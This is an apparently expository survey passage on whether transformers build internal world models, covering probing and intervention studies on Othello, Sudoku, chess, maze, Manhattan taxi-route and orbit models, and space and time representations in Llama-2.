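Updating an Othello board one move at a time can take 60 sequential steps. Othello-GPT has only 8 layers, so it must do much of this work in parallel. Nanda and colleagues found some of the mechanisms involved. Attention heads in the first layer copy the list of played squares to the current token position, after which a probe distinguishes empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9% accuracy. Some heads attend only to one player's moves. The model also has linear directions for which discs the latest move flipped, and subtracting one of these directions changes the predicted moves roughly as it should (0.49 errors, against 1.69 without the edit).

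*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 post by Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues, suggests that the model probably has no compact procedure for updating the board and instead relies on many independent rules, each for a small part of it. For example, one neuron in an early layer fires when the latest move was A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4. It shifts the representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs", since the player who has just moved is now the opponent. This rule is often right, because a disc on A4 often traps the discs next to it, and later layers usually correct the error when it is wrong. The neuron does not do the same for other rows, even though their geometry is identical.

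The model seems to work out legal moves from the board in a similar way. Othello has 1,036 patterns of discs that make a particular move legal, or 15 to 18 for each square. Lin and colleagues found 610 neurons that each detect a group of these patterns for one move almost perfectly. Neurons of this kind in just three of the middle and later layers covered 75% of the patterns. Other neurons respond mainly to the move number, which is useful because corner squares are rarely legal early in a game.

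The causal evidence for these neurons is weaker. Removing pattern neurons from the middle layers lowered the probability of the relevant move by only 1.5% on average. Removing them from the last layer raised it by 15%, so those neurons suppress the move. Lin and colleagues call their post an interim report and say they cannot rule out a single compact algorithm running alongside the rules.

Some replies to the post question whether local rules and an algorithm are really alternatives. One reader points out that a compiled program for checking legal moves also runs as a long series of local checks. If a machine ran them all at once, they would have no order, and an observer might see only unrelated rules. Another reader explains why a transformer could hardly avoid relying on local rules. If the board after move 20 is complete at layer 5, the computation for move 21 can use it only from layer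 6 onwards, which is too late if the board after move 21 must also be complete at layer 5. The computation for move 21 therefore has to use partial results that are probably correct.

Whether reliance on local rules counts against a world model depends on which of the four conditions is at stake. A board computed by many small rules can still be decodable, and later layers can still use it. The pattern neurons are evidence of this use because they detect arrangements of discs. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes the same two steps, in which the model first updates its board and then predicts legal moves from it.

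The objection is stronger against structure and equivalence. The rules of Othello are the same everywhere on the board, so a rule that works for A4 and has to be relearned for each of the other rows matches them poorly. A collection of such narrow rules may also fail on unusual boards or give different results when two sequences of moves lead to the same position. According to Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, Vafa and colleagues found this second failure in a version trained on championship games, but not in the one trained on synthetic games. Cao and colleagues also found that the total probability the synthetic version gives to illegal moves grows as the game goes on, reaching 7.1% at move 58, even though its top prediction is almost always legal.

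The model can also predict moves without relying entirely on the board. Nanda and colleagues found that from about move 30, it often computes the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. Editing the board late in the game still changed the predictions as intended, with 0.11 errors against a baseline of 1.99, so the model seems to combine a shortcut with the board. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe can read the board from a one-layer version, but that only deeper versions use the board to predict moves. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg reasonably conclude from such results that Othello-GPT has a world model that explains only part of its behaviour.

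### Rows, columns and boxes in a Sudoku model

A Sudoku player fills a 9 × 9 grid so that each row, each column and each of nine 3 × 3 boxes contains every digit from 1 to 9 once. Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, trained an 8-layer transformer on the written steps of a Sudoku-solving program. Each token places one digit in one cell, and special markers show where the clues end and where the program starts or abandons a guess. The model trained on 2.7 million puzzles and completely solved 97.5% of 150,000 new ones.

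Following the Othello work, Kniazev and Fijalkow first trained linear probes to read the contents of each cell from the activation at the marker after the clues. Accuracy levelled off at about 80%. They then tried 243 probes for facts such as whether row 4 contains a 7, and these were perfect from layer 4 onwards. Probes for whether a digit is still possible in a cell were also perfect, at least in layers 4 to 6.

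The last two results are closely connected. A digit is possible in an empty cell exactly when it is absent from the cell's row, column and box, so a probe can add up three "present" values and check that the total is zero. If the direction for "7 is possible here" is a sum of three perpendicular directions of equal length, then the directions for two cells that share only a row should have a cosine similarity of 1/3, and those for two cells that share a row and a box should have 2/3. Kniazev and Fijalkow measured about 0.33 and 0.65, and nearly zero for cells that share nothing, which supports this explanation.

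These facts do not determine what a cell contains. For example, row 4, column 2 and the box where they cross may each contain a 7 while the crossing cell is empty. As with "mine" and "yours", the obvious target for a probe, here the contents of each cell, was the wrong one. The model's representation follows the rules of Sudoku, which apply to rows, columns and boxes.

Perfect accuracy is less impressive here than in Othello. At the end of the clues, a row contains a 7 if any of nine possible tokens has appeared, so a simple sum over the input gives the answer. Under Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's condition that no equally simple function may read the state from the input, this would not count as learned. Cell contents would fail the same condition, since a single token reveals them. The informative result is that the model still represents which digits are in each row cleanly, but not the contents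 of each cell.

To test whether the model uses this summary, Kniazev and Fijalkow compared two activations in each of 300 puzzles, one at the end of the clues and one at the next step, where the model places a digit in a cell. They copied the values along three directions, which represent that digit's presence in the cell's row, column and box, from the later activation into the earlier one. The edited activation indicates that the digit is already present in all three, so the model should no longer place it there. At layer 4, the edit lowered the placement's average score from 16.8 to −7.9 and changed the top prediction in more than 99% of cases.

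That last figure is weak evidence on its own, because the same edit in the earliest layers, where the stable representation has not yet formed, also changed the top prediction at least 95% of the time. A large disturbance may be enough to change it. The result at layer 4 is stronger evidence. There, the new top prediction was a valid placement on the original board in 73% of cases, which suggests that the edited model was still solving the puzzle. Kniazev and Fijalkow acknowledge that they tried only one kind of edit, but they also tested individual components.

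### From the clues to a placement

If an empty cell in a Sudoku puzzle has 1, 2 and 3 in its row, 4, 5 and 6 in its column, and 8 and 9 in its box, it must be 7. Solvers call such a cell a naked single, and filling one is the most common kind of step in the training data.

In the middle layers, attention heads collect information about which digits are already placed, and many of them attend mainly to one group of cells. One head in layer 4 attends to columns 4 to 6, and one in layer 6 attends to the central box. The column head lowers a digit's score in every cell of a column that already contains the digit, and raises it if the column does not. In the example, the column head lowers the scores of 4, 5 and 6, and the box head lowers those of 8 and 9. When Kniazev and Fijalkow replaced the column head's output with its average, the scores of illegal placements in its columns rose by 1.43.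 In a comparison group that the head does not specialise in, they fell by 0.17.

By the time the residual stream reaches the last MLP, 7 has the highest score of the nine digits for this cell. Across more than a million naked singles, the correct digit was ahead at this stage in 98.8% of cases. The model still has to choose this cell over all the others. For that it has 91 neurons in the last MLP, one for each of 71 cells and two for each of the other 10. Each fires only when its own cell has exactly one possible digit, and it then raises the scores of all nine digits there by almost the same amount. With invented scores, the effect looks like this:

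| Placement | Before the last MLP | After it |
|---|---|---|
| 7 in the forced cell | 6 | 17 |
| 2 in the forced cell | −4 | 7 |
| 1 in a cell with two possible digits | 7 | 7 |
| 3 in that same cell | 7 | 7 |

If these were the only options, the probability of the correct placement would rise from about 16% to more than 99.9%. The neuron can do this without representing which digit is correct, because 7 already scores higher than 2, and boosting both equally keeps it higher.

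Kniazev and Fijalkow tested this on 1,000 boards with two naked singles each. They took the neuron for the cell the model was about to fill and replaced its activation with its average. The correct digit's score fell by 11.4 and its probability by 0.59, while the score for the other naked single rose by 0.66. The result is well controlled because both cells are on the same board in the same forward pass, and only the targeted cell's placement was suppressed.

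The account is unusually complete for a neural network, but it covers only one kind of step. Kniazev and Fijalkow do not trace how the model handles a digit that has only one possible place in a row, or how it chooses a guess. They also do not explain how the heads select the cells they attend to.

### Chess and mazes

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained a model to predict the next character in records of real chess games. Linear probes recovered the board from the model's activations, and editing this internal board changed the model's moves. Karvonen also found that the model estimates the players' skill, which the rules of the game do not determine. Estimating skill helps prediction because strong and weak players choose different moves. Adding a vector for high skill to the activations raised the model's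 win rate by a factor of up to 2.6. The model could evidently play better than it usually did, as one might expect of a model trained to imitate players of mixed ability.

These results all concern the current position and the players. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, by Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, reports evidence that the network in the chess engine Leela Chess Zero also represents future moves.

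Work on mazes relies less on choosing the right target for a probe. *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (2024) uses sparse autoencoders, networks that learn, without labels, to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features from a large set. Some of these features represent a single connection in the maze, such as the open passage between two neighbouring cells. In one of the models, a feature common to all connections works together with the specific ones. Researchers still needed labels to identify these features afterwards, and the method can miss a state that the model represents. When Huben and colleagues applied it to Othello-GPT in 2024, they found only 9 of 180 board-state features, although linear probes could already read almost the whole board.

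## Correct maps and wrong turns in models of taxi routes

The evidence that game-playing models represent the board internally came mostly from probes and edits. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, judged models by their outputs instead. A model that tracks the state should allow the same set of continuations after two histories that end in the same state, and different sets after two that end in different states.

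The idea comes from the Myhill-Nerode theorem, a 1950s result about automata, which are systems with fixed rules for moving between states. In the smallest automaton that describes a set of valid sequences, for any two states, at least one continuation is valid from one but not the other. The difference may appear only after several moves, so a test of the next move alone can miss it.

### A grid with four junctions

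A city block has a junction at each of its four corners. Two-way streets run along the north, east and south sides, but the west side has no street. Every ride starts at the northwest corner.

| Junction | Legal moves |
|---|---|
| Northwest | east |
| Northeast | west, south |
| Southeast | west, north |
| Southwest | east |

The histories "east, west, east" and "east, south, north" both end at the northeast corner, so a model should allow the same continuations after both. A language model gives every move some probability, so Vafa and colleagues count a continuation as allowed if each of its moves has a probability above 1%. A model that gives "west" a probability of 40% after the first history and 0.5% after the second fails on this pair.

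The histories "east, west" and "east, south, west" end at the northwest and southwest corners, respectively. East is the only legal move from either corner, but the sequences "east, south" and "east, west, east, south" are legal only from the northwest corner. They are the only sequences of up to five moves that are legal from the northwest corner and first become illegal from the southwest corner at the last move.

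Suppose a model records only which side of the block the taxi is on, and predicts "east" on the west side and "west" on the east side. Its predictions are always legal, and they are the same for any two histories that reach the same corner, because those histories also reach the same side. But the model can't distinguish the northern corner from the southern corner on either side.

Three scores capture these differences:

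- The compression score is the share of pairs of histories ending in the same state that the model treats alike. For each pair, the researchers sample 30 continuations from the model after one history and check that the model also allows them after the other.
- Distinction recall takes the continuations that really separate two states and measures the share that the model allows after one history and rejects after the other.
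- Distinction precision takes the continuations by which the model separates two histories and measures the share that really do separate the states.

The model that tracks only the side scores 1 on compression and 0 on recall for the two western corners. A model that gets "east, south" right but wrongly rejects "east, west, east, south" after both histories has a recall of 0.5. Next-move tests have the same weakness in a variant of Connect Four that Vafa and colleagues describe, which has 7 columns and 1,000 rows and is played until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, with no record of the game, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

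### Taxi rides and Othello games

Vafa and colleagues applied the test to a map of Manhattan with 4,580 junctions and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gives an origin, a destination and a list of moves, each in one of eight compass directions. They trained one model on the shortest routes between the pickup and drop-off points of real taxi rides, and a second on "noisy" shortest routes, computed after adding random traffic delays. They trained a third on 91 million random walks, where the destination is the place where the walk stopped.

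| Training routes | Top move legal | Probe finds junction | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The percentages of legal moves are rounded, and no model was perfect. The random-walk model could tell different states apart, but it treated histories that lead to the same state alike only half the time. That result depends on how probable a move must be to count as allowed. With a threshold of 0.01%, the model's compression score rises to 0.79 and its recall is still 0.97, while the shortest-route model's compression score is only 0.36.

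The detour test sometimes replaces the model's chosen move with another legal one, either picked at random or the one the model ranks last, but always leaves a possible route to the destination. The shortest-route model completed 99% of rides without detours, 69% when each move had a 1% chance of a random detour, and 8% when the chance was 10%. With a 75% chance of a detour at each move, the random-walk model still completed 74% of rides when the detours were random and 51% when they were the moves it ranked last. The shortest-route model had never seen a ride leave the shortest route, so it had little reason to learn how to recover from a detour.

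Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed a map from each model's rides. Their algorithm started from the real junctions and added a false street only when a ride could not otherwise continue. The random-walk model's map had streets labelled northwest that headed east, and others that would have needed flyovers. When the researchers added errors to correct rides at the model's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to Manhattan. They concluded that the model was not just making occasional mistakes with a correct map.

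The Othello results also depended on the training data. Othello-GPT trained on synthetic games had a compression score of 0.98 and a recall of 1.00, while the version trained on championship games scored 0.00 and 0.27. The low compression score may overstate the championship model's problem. Two openings that lead to the same board can still be evidence of different player skill, which Karvonen's chess model did estimate, so a good predictor of human games should sometimes treat them differently. But this doesn't explain the championship model's results on the detour test. With a 10% chance of a random move, it produced a fully legal game only 5% of the time, compared with 97% for the synthetic version.

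The paper also tested language models trained on ordinary text, using puzzles about seating three people. GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the clues allowed only one arrangement. But its compression score was only 0.21, which means that when two lists of clues left the same arrangements open, it often judged a further clue possible after one list and impossible after the other.

### The map inside the random-walk model

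A model can produce bad routes because its map is wrong or because it tracks the taxi's position on a good map poorly. Beckmann and colleagues examined the internals of the random-walk model to find out which was responsible. The model has 48 layers and a 1,600-dimensional residual stream. To get a direction for each junction, they averaged the activations from training rides that pass through it and subtracted the average over all junctions. They then decoded new activations by finding the closest junction average. At layer 18, this method was right at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of junctions.

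Vafa and colleagues already knew that a probe could find the junction, so this result alone does not answer them. The teleportation edit tests whether the model uses the information. The researchers choose two junctions that are each one move from the same destination, but in different directions. When the taxi reaches one of them, they subtract the vector for that junction from the activation at layer 11 and add the vector for the other. If the model uses this information, its next move should be the one that reaches the destination from the second junction.

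In a sample of 200 cases, the model never made that move without the edit. It made the move 93% of the time with the edit, and 8% of the time when the researchers used the directions of random junctions instead. In the full test, the edit succeeded at least once for 99.3% of junctions, and in more than half of the cases for 94.0% of junctions. The second figure is more informative because a single success is an easy standard to meet.

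A map needs streets as well as junctions, so Beckmann and colleagues ran two tests for streets. In the steering test, they added a junction's direction to the activations, gave the model a move, and measured which junction's direction grew most afterwards. Out of 4,516 candidate junctions, the correct next junction ranked first for 76.6% of streets and in the top five for 93.3%. In the probing test, they trained a linear probe for each of the eight moves to predict the next junction from the current activation. The probes were right 89.2% of the time at junctions left out of their training, compared with 0.03% when the researchers shuffled the answers.

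A probe might get some answers right from geography, because latitude and longitude are also linearly readable from the junction directions, and the next junction to the north is usually a short way north. The steering test avoids this problem by changing the model's own computation, but it puts the model in an artificial situation with only one earlier position. As a smaller model was trained, its steering score fell from 59.3% to 32.2% while the probe's accuracy rose. Beckmann and colleagues therefore treat a good steering score as evidence that a model represents streets, but do not treat a poor one as evidence that it doesn't.

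Beckmann and colleagues found a plane in the model's activation space where the angle gives the compass direction from the taxi to its destination, with a median error of 18.1 degrees. When they set this "goal compass" to a chosen direction, the taxi followed it for 12 moves with the same median error. When they removed it, the share of rides that reached a destination 18 to 32 moves away fell from 94% to 23%, although more than 99% of moves remained legal. Removing a random plane had almost no effect. The model evidently stores the street layout separately from the direction of travel.

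### How a correct map leads to illegal moves

The model's residual stream has 1,600 dimensions but contains 4,516 junction directions, and 244 dimensions account for 90% of their variance. The directions are therefore in superposition. Each junction's direction is on average about 48 degrees from its nearest neighbour's, so an activation along one also projects onto the other at about two-thirds of its strength.

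For example, if the model represents the true junction at strength 300, the reading along the neighbouring direction is 200 even though the taxi is not there. Random variation would have to overcome that gap of 100 to put the neighbour ahead. If the true signal falls to 150, the neighbour's reading falls to 100, and variation only has to overcome a gap of 50. The model may then favour a move that is legal at the wrong junction and illegal at the real one.

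Many of these errors are harmless. Junctions with the same legal moves tend to have similar directions, so when the model confuses two of them, its next move is often still legal. The model can then recover by using positions recorded at earlier tokens. On rides of 27 to 34 moves, erasing all of those earlier positions cut decoding accuracy from 99.8% to 14.8%, while erasing all but the last six cut it only to 91.7%.

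Serious errors were concentrated in situations that almost never occurred in training. In the rides that Vafa and colleagues used to draw their map, the origin and destination were a median of 32 moves apart, compared with 9 in training. In ordinary rides, 0.1% of positions came after at least 60 moves with at least 20 still to go. In the test, such positions made up 5.4% of the total and accounted for 57.4% of the rides that left the map. The model's signal for the true junction was much weaker at these positions.

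To check that this caused the illegal moves, Beckmann and colleagues weakened the signal and added noise in rides that were going well, and the model began to make illegal moves. They also removed the noise from rides that were about to fail. Where a wrong junction that overlapped with the true one had become the strongest, this cut the probability of an illegal move by 80%, but these cases made up only a quarter of the illegal moves. In another 29%, the position signal had broken down so badly that the strongest wrong junction hardly overlapped with the true one, so overlap does not explain every failure.

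The same account explains a puzzling result in the compression test. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of histories, 94 of which failed the test. In every pair, including the failures, both histories decoded to the correct shared junction. The failures arose later, when the model lost track of its position while following the long continuations.

They tested this by keeping 60 pairs of 12-move histories fixed and changing only the destination. With destinations 1 to 4 moves away, 98.3% of pairs passed. With destinations 61 to 99 moves away, only 16.7% did, although decoding at the end of the histories was correct in 419 of 420 cases across all distances. A single move below the threshold fails the whole pair, and in the longest group, where the median continuation was 85 moves, 30 continuations contain about 2,550 moves. Vafa and colleagues had seen a related pattern in the random-walk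 model, whose compression score was 100% when they checked only the next move.

The position signal is weaker after less predictable routes, so two routes to the same junction can leave signals of different strengths. This difference may not affect the next move but can affect a move 50 steps later. The compression test correctly detected that the model treats such routes differently, but this does not show that the model has put junctions or streets in the wrong place.

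### What the reanalysis does not rescue

The models trained on shortest routes appeared to have much less accurate internal maps. The same method decoded 12.7% of junctions with at least 90% accuracy in the shortest-route model, and 17.1% in the noisy one. The street probes were right 23.5% and 12.2% of the time, respectively. Both models had a fairly accurate goal compass, so they could head towards a destination without a reliable map of the streets in between.

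The size of this gap depends partly on the method. In a separate experiment on the shortest-route model, decoding by the closest average identified 53.9% of positions, while a trained linear probe identified 92.3%, consistent with the 91% in Vafa and colleagues' original results. The simpler method therefore often misses position information that the model contains. Although the probe was better at reading positions, its directions were worse for changing them: teleportation succeeded 20.5% of the time with the probe's directions, compared with 35.5% with the averages.

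Random walks worked better even though the noisy-route model had the same architecture and processed more training tokens, about 8.4 billion compared with 4.7 billion, so the amount of training does not explain the difference. Random walks visit streets that no efficient route would use and return to the same places by many paths, which makes tracking location more useful for a model's predictions.

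Beckmann and colleagues also tried to repair the random-walk model by adding the direction of the true junction after every move:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Rides without an illegal move | 91.5% | 97.3% |
| Successful rides with detours | 63.1% | 71.9% |
| Compression score | 0.524 | 0.691 |

The improvement shows that the rest of the model can use a better position signal. But more than a quarter of the detour rides still failed, even though the researchers kept supplying the correct position. A smaller model that trained for longer did better without help, completing 77.5% of detour rides, although its compression score was about the same as the large model's before the repair.

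### Learning new tasks from a few examples

A model might use a map to predict routes but be unable to use it for anything else. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training models further on new tasks. Many functions fit a small set of examples equally well, and a learner's inductive bias is its tendency to choose some of them over others. A model that organises its inputs by state should prefer functions that depend on the state.

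Their inductive-bias probe, which is a procedure for training and testing a model rather than a classifier fitted to its activations, works as follows when there is a finite number of states:

1. The researchers give every state a random label, 0 or 1, and make a small dataset of histories with the labels of their final states.
2. They train a copy of the model on this dataset and record its answers for other histories.
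3. They repeat this with new random labels and a fresh copy of the model, using 100 datasets in all.
4. They check how often two histories that end in the same state get the same answer, and how often histories that end in different states get different ones.

On the four-junction grid, one dataset might assign the label 1 to the northeast corner and include the history "east, west, east". A copy trained on that example should also answer 1 for "east, south, north", which ends at the same corner. A single match could be luck, so the researchers use many datasets.

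For Othello, they rescaled both scores so that 0 means an uninformative model and 1 a perfect one. A transformer trained on Othello games scored 0.70 for treating the same board alike and 0.62 for separating different boards. An untrained transformer scored 0.71 and 0.84, so by this measure training on games had not helped. It did help with more natural tasks, such as saying which player had more discs, where it raised accuracy from 75.4% to 95.6%. A model that represents the board square by square may reasonably give similar boards similar answers, which lowers its score when the labels are arbitrary.

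The Othello model was also more likely to confuse two boards if they had the same legal moves. Vafa and colleagues suggest that models recover only as much of the board as they need for the next move. Beckmann and colleagues reply that grouping states by their legal moves is compatible with a detailed map. Their taxi model groups junctions this way but still distinguishes almost all of them, and the grouping makes its errors less harmful. Grouping alone is therefore weak evidence against a world model, although the taxi result doesn't explain the low scores on Othello.

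### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

The best-known experiment in the 2025 paper tested whether a transformer that predicts planetary orbits would learn Newton's law of gravity. Kepler had described the orbits as ellipses, and Newton later explained the ellipses with a law that also applies to other problems. Vafa and colleagues trained a model with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, written as the coordinates of each planet at regular intervals. Its predictions for new systems were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999.

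Here the state consists of masses, relative positions and relative velocities. Because these are continuous, the researchers replaced the random labels with simple functions of the state. They compared the model with an "oracle", a simple predictor given the true state. The model often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones, while the oracle's answers followed the state.

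They then trained the model to predict the force on each planet. Newton's law gives its size as

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and r is the distance between them. For our own solar system, they supplied 1% of the true forces, and the model predicted the rest poorly. On a larger set of simulated systems, they used symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to describe the model's predictions. Five samples gave five different formulas, and none was Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance at all. The same search recovered the correct law from the oracle's predictions in all five samples.

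Symbolic regression returns some formula for any set of predictions, however irregular, so the strange formulas do not show that the model computes cosines of masses. The oracle also received each planet's mass, which no model could work out from the orbit alone because a planet's mass has almost no effect on its orbit around a much heavier sun. Vafa and colleagues partly corrected for this by including two force values from each test system in the training data. They also trained a model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses affect the motion. Symbolic regression then gave F ∝ m₁/eʳ, which is still wrong, so missing information about mass cannot fully explain the incorrect formulas.

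In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue that the way the data was encoded was partly to blame. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token. Each token starts with a random embedding, so the embeddings of neighbouring positions are initially no more similar than those of distant ones. After training, a linear probe recovered the coordinates from the embeddings with an R² of only about 0.86, and a circular orbit turned into a set of fuzzy clumps. A model that cannot measure distance accurately will have trouble computing a force that depends on the square of the distance.

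In a simpler experiment with waves in one dimension, Liu and colleagues measured how this error depends on the amount of training data D and the number of intervals V:

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 D^(−1.15) V^(1.33)

Doubling the number of intervals multiplies the error by about 2.5, and doubling the data divides it by about 2.2. Finer intervals can therefore make a model's map of space worse unless the data grows faster than the number of intervals.

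They solved this by giving the model the coordinates as plain numbers. Small errors then build up when the model predicts one position from another, so they added noise to the training inputs, which reduced the buildup. With a long context, the resulting model fitted an ellipse to all the earlier positions and continued the curve, as Kepler would have done. When they restricted the model to the most recent positions, they found representations of force inside it.

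The restriction matters because, over short intervals, Newton's law determines a planet's next position from its last two, whereas a model given the whole orbit can use Kepler's method, which is easier. This reply shows that transformers can learn something like Newton's law under suitable conditions. It also supports the narrower claim of Vafa and colleagues, since a model could predict accurately while using Kepler's method instead of Newton's. Liu and colleagues describe orbits with one planet and a sun of fixed mass, so they do not test whether a model learns how force depends on mass.

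### What outputs and activations can each establish

A behavioural test can show that a model is unreliable, whatever the model contains. A correct map doesn't help a driver avoid a closed road if the model fails to use it. A pass is harder to interpret, because it applies only to the situations tested and a poor model can pass for the wrong reason. Early in the training of the smaller taxi model, Beckmann and colleagues measured a compression score of 0.404 when only 1.8% of its rides stayed on the map. The model treated matching histories alike by making the same mistakes after both.

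Internal tests can locate a fault only if they examine the right part of the computation. *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) shows this in control agents, which, unlike language models, have a separate component for predicting the results of actions. In one test, the agent had to swing up and balance a pole on a moving cart. The researchers gave it a perfect record of the current state but added noise to its predictions of the next one. Probes still read the state perfectly, but the agent performed worse. Conversely, some trained agents did well at their tasks even though their internal predictions went wrong within a few steps. Decoding the current state is therefore weak evidence that a model updates it correctly, so the tests for streets provide information that the 99.6% figure for junctions cannot.

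Both kinds of test also require researchers to know the true states. They had a complete map of Manhattan for the taxi models and Newton's equations for the planets. Nobody has an equivalent description of the states behind ordinary text, so studies of larger language models have had to focus on small parts of the world where the right answer is known, such as the locations of cities.

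## Places, dates and described situations in models trained on ordinary text

A model trained on ordinary text needs lasting facts that its weights can store, such as that Paris is in France, and facts that hold only in the situation a prompt describes, such as that Ann has the key. Beckmann and Queloz group both under "state-of-the-world understanding", but the two need different tests, because a probe for lasting knowledge may pick up only which words usually appear near a name, while one for a described situation may pick up only which words are in the prompt.

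### A map and a timeline in Llama-2

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tried to extract a literal map of the world from models trained on text. They collected six sets of names with known locations or dates and ran each name through Llama-2, a family of open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They saved the residual stream at the last token of each name and trained linear probes on it. These are the R² scores for names left out of the probes' training, 60% of the way through the layers:

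| Names | Number | Probe predicts | 7 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 39,585 | latitude, longitude | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Places in the United States | 29,997 | latitude, longitude | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | latitude, longitude | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | year of death | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | release date | 0.79 | 0.89 |
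| News headlines | 28,389 | publication date | 0.56 | 0.75 |

The probes use ridge regression, which chooses the weights W that minimise

‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

where each row of A is the activation for one name and each row of Y is its true location or date. The second term penalises large weights, which makes it harder for the probe to memorise individual names. Replacing the linear probes with small neural networks hardly improved the scores and sometimes lowered them, so a linear readout captures almost everything these probes could find.

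Accuracy rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Asking for the location before giving the name made little difference, which suggests that the model retrieves the information even when the prompt doesn't ask for it. Putting ten random tokens before the name lowered accuracy more than Gurnee and Tegmark had expected.

They also described how a probe could produce such a map from a model that has none. If the model had one feature for each country and no coordinates, a latitude probe could give "in France" a weight of 46, "in Japan" 36 and "in Australia" −25. It would then place every French town at latitude 46. The probe would score highly, but it would have learned the layout of the countries from its training labels.

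To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark trained the probe with one country left out at a time, then used it to locate places in that country. For each place, they measured the share of all places whose predicted locations were closer to its true location than its own predicted location was. This error is 0 for a perfect map and 0.5 for random guessing. For the largest model, it rose from 0.07 to 0.16 when the country was left out. For historical figures, leaving out a century raised it only from 0.115 to 0.119. Within New York City, leaving out a borough raised it from 0.26 to 0.43, which is not far from chance.

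The probes usually placed a country left out of their training data in the right direction from the others but at the wrong coordinates. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model has spatial features of its own, because it might instead have yes-or-no features for regions that cross national borders. Probes trained without one type of place, such as natural landmarks, could still locate it fairly well, so the model seems to use much the same directions in its activations for cities and lakes.

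### Neurons for space and time

Gurnee and Tegmark then looked for single neurons whose weights point in nearly the same direction as a probe. One neuron in layer 19 of the smallest model has a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. They gave the model a title and its creator, followed by "was written in 19", and fixed the neuron at a range of values. This changed the decade the model predicted for the one song, one film and one book they tried.

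They also set four neurons to zero, one at a time, and listed the ten Wikipedia passages where each change hurt prediction most. Zeroing one of the space neurons cut the probability of "Europe" after "Mount Etna, one of the tallest active volcanoes in" by a factor of about seven. For the time neuron in layer 19, the correct next token was a digit of a year in only two of the ten passages, and part of a title or name in the other eight. This neuron may help the model recall works from a certain period, which is different from using a timeline to put events in order.

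These interventions show that the model uses some neurons related to place and date, but not that it works out facts about a city from its position on the map. Testing that would require moving the city's representation along the latitude and longitude directions and checking whether the model's answers about its climate, neighbours and distances changed to match. Gurnee and Tegmark only conjecture that the codes belong to a fuller world model that takes part in inference.

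### How much of the map is already in the words

Texts about neighbouring places share vocabulary, and so do texts about people of the same century. A probe could therefore recover a rough map from word associations alone. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested this on Gurnee and Tegmark's places and historical figures. He replaced the activations with static word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector computed from the words that tend to occur near it. Each name is represented by the average of its words' vectors, with no layers and no context.

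He also tried vectors for whole Wikipedia articles. These are fixed too, but Paris in France and Paris in Texas have separate ones, so the vector already settles which place the name refers to. The table compares them on names that have such a vector:

| Representation | Latitude / longitude R² | Median error (km) | Year of death R² | Median error (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 | 0.54 | 175 |
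| Wikipedia article vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 | 0.80 | 109 |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion parameters | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 | 0.74 | 124 |
| Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 | 0.82 | 84 |

Averaged word vectors account for about half of the variation in location and date. The article vectors do about as well as Llama-2 on dates but clearly worse on places, where Llama-2's typical error is less than a third of theirs. On R² for places, they do about as well as Pythia, an older family of open models.

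Barenholtz then asked what the models' extra accuracy consists of. Guessing the average position of each place's country scores 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, and guessing from each person's century alone scores almost exactly 1. High scores therefore depend mostly on getting the country or century right. Within countries, Llama-2's predictions have a correlation of 0.35 with true latitude and 0.23 with longitude. Within centuries, the correlation with year of death is 0.12, so the "timeline" of historical figures places people in the right century but hardly orders them within it.

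When he left out a whole continent, every representation did worse than a constant guess at the average location. Llama-2 had an R² of −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude. This is a harder test than leaving out one country, whose neighbours remain in the probe's training data, but a probe that had found a general direction for longitude should still have done better. Llama-2 generalised slightly to missing periods of history, with an R² of 0.19, while the static vectors scored below zero.

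One of Barenholtz's results, however, shows that Llama-2 has some information about position beyond country membership and the simple word associations in static vectors. He removed from Llama-2's activations everything that a linear map could predict from a place's country and trained a new probe on what was left. The new probe could no longer tell countries apart, but its correlations within countries rose to 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. The first probe had evidently lost detail within countries by fitting the differences between them. After he also removed what static vectors could predict, the correlations were still 0.46 and 0.39.

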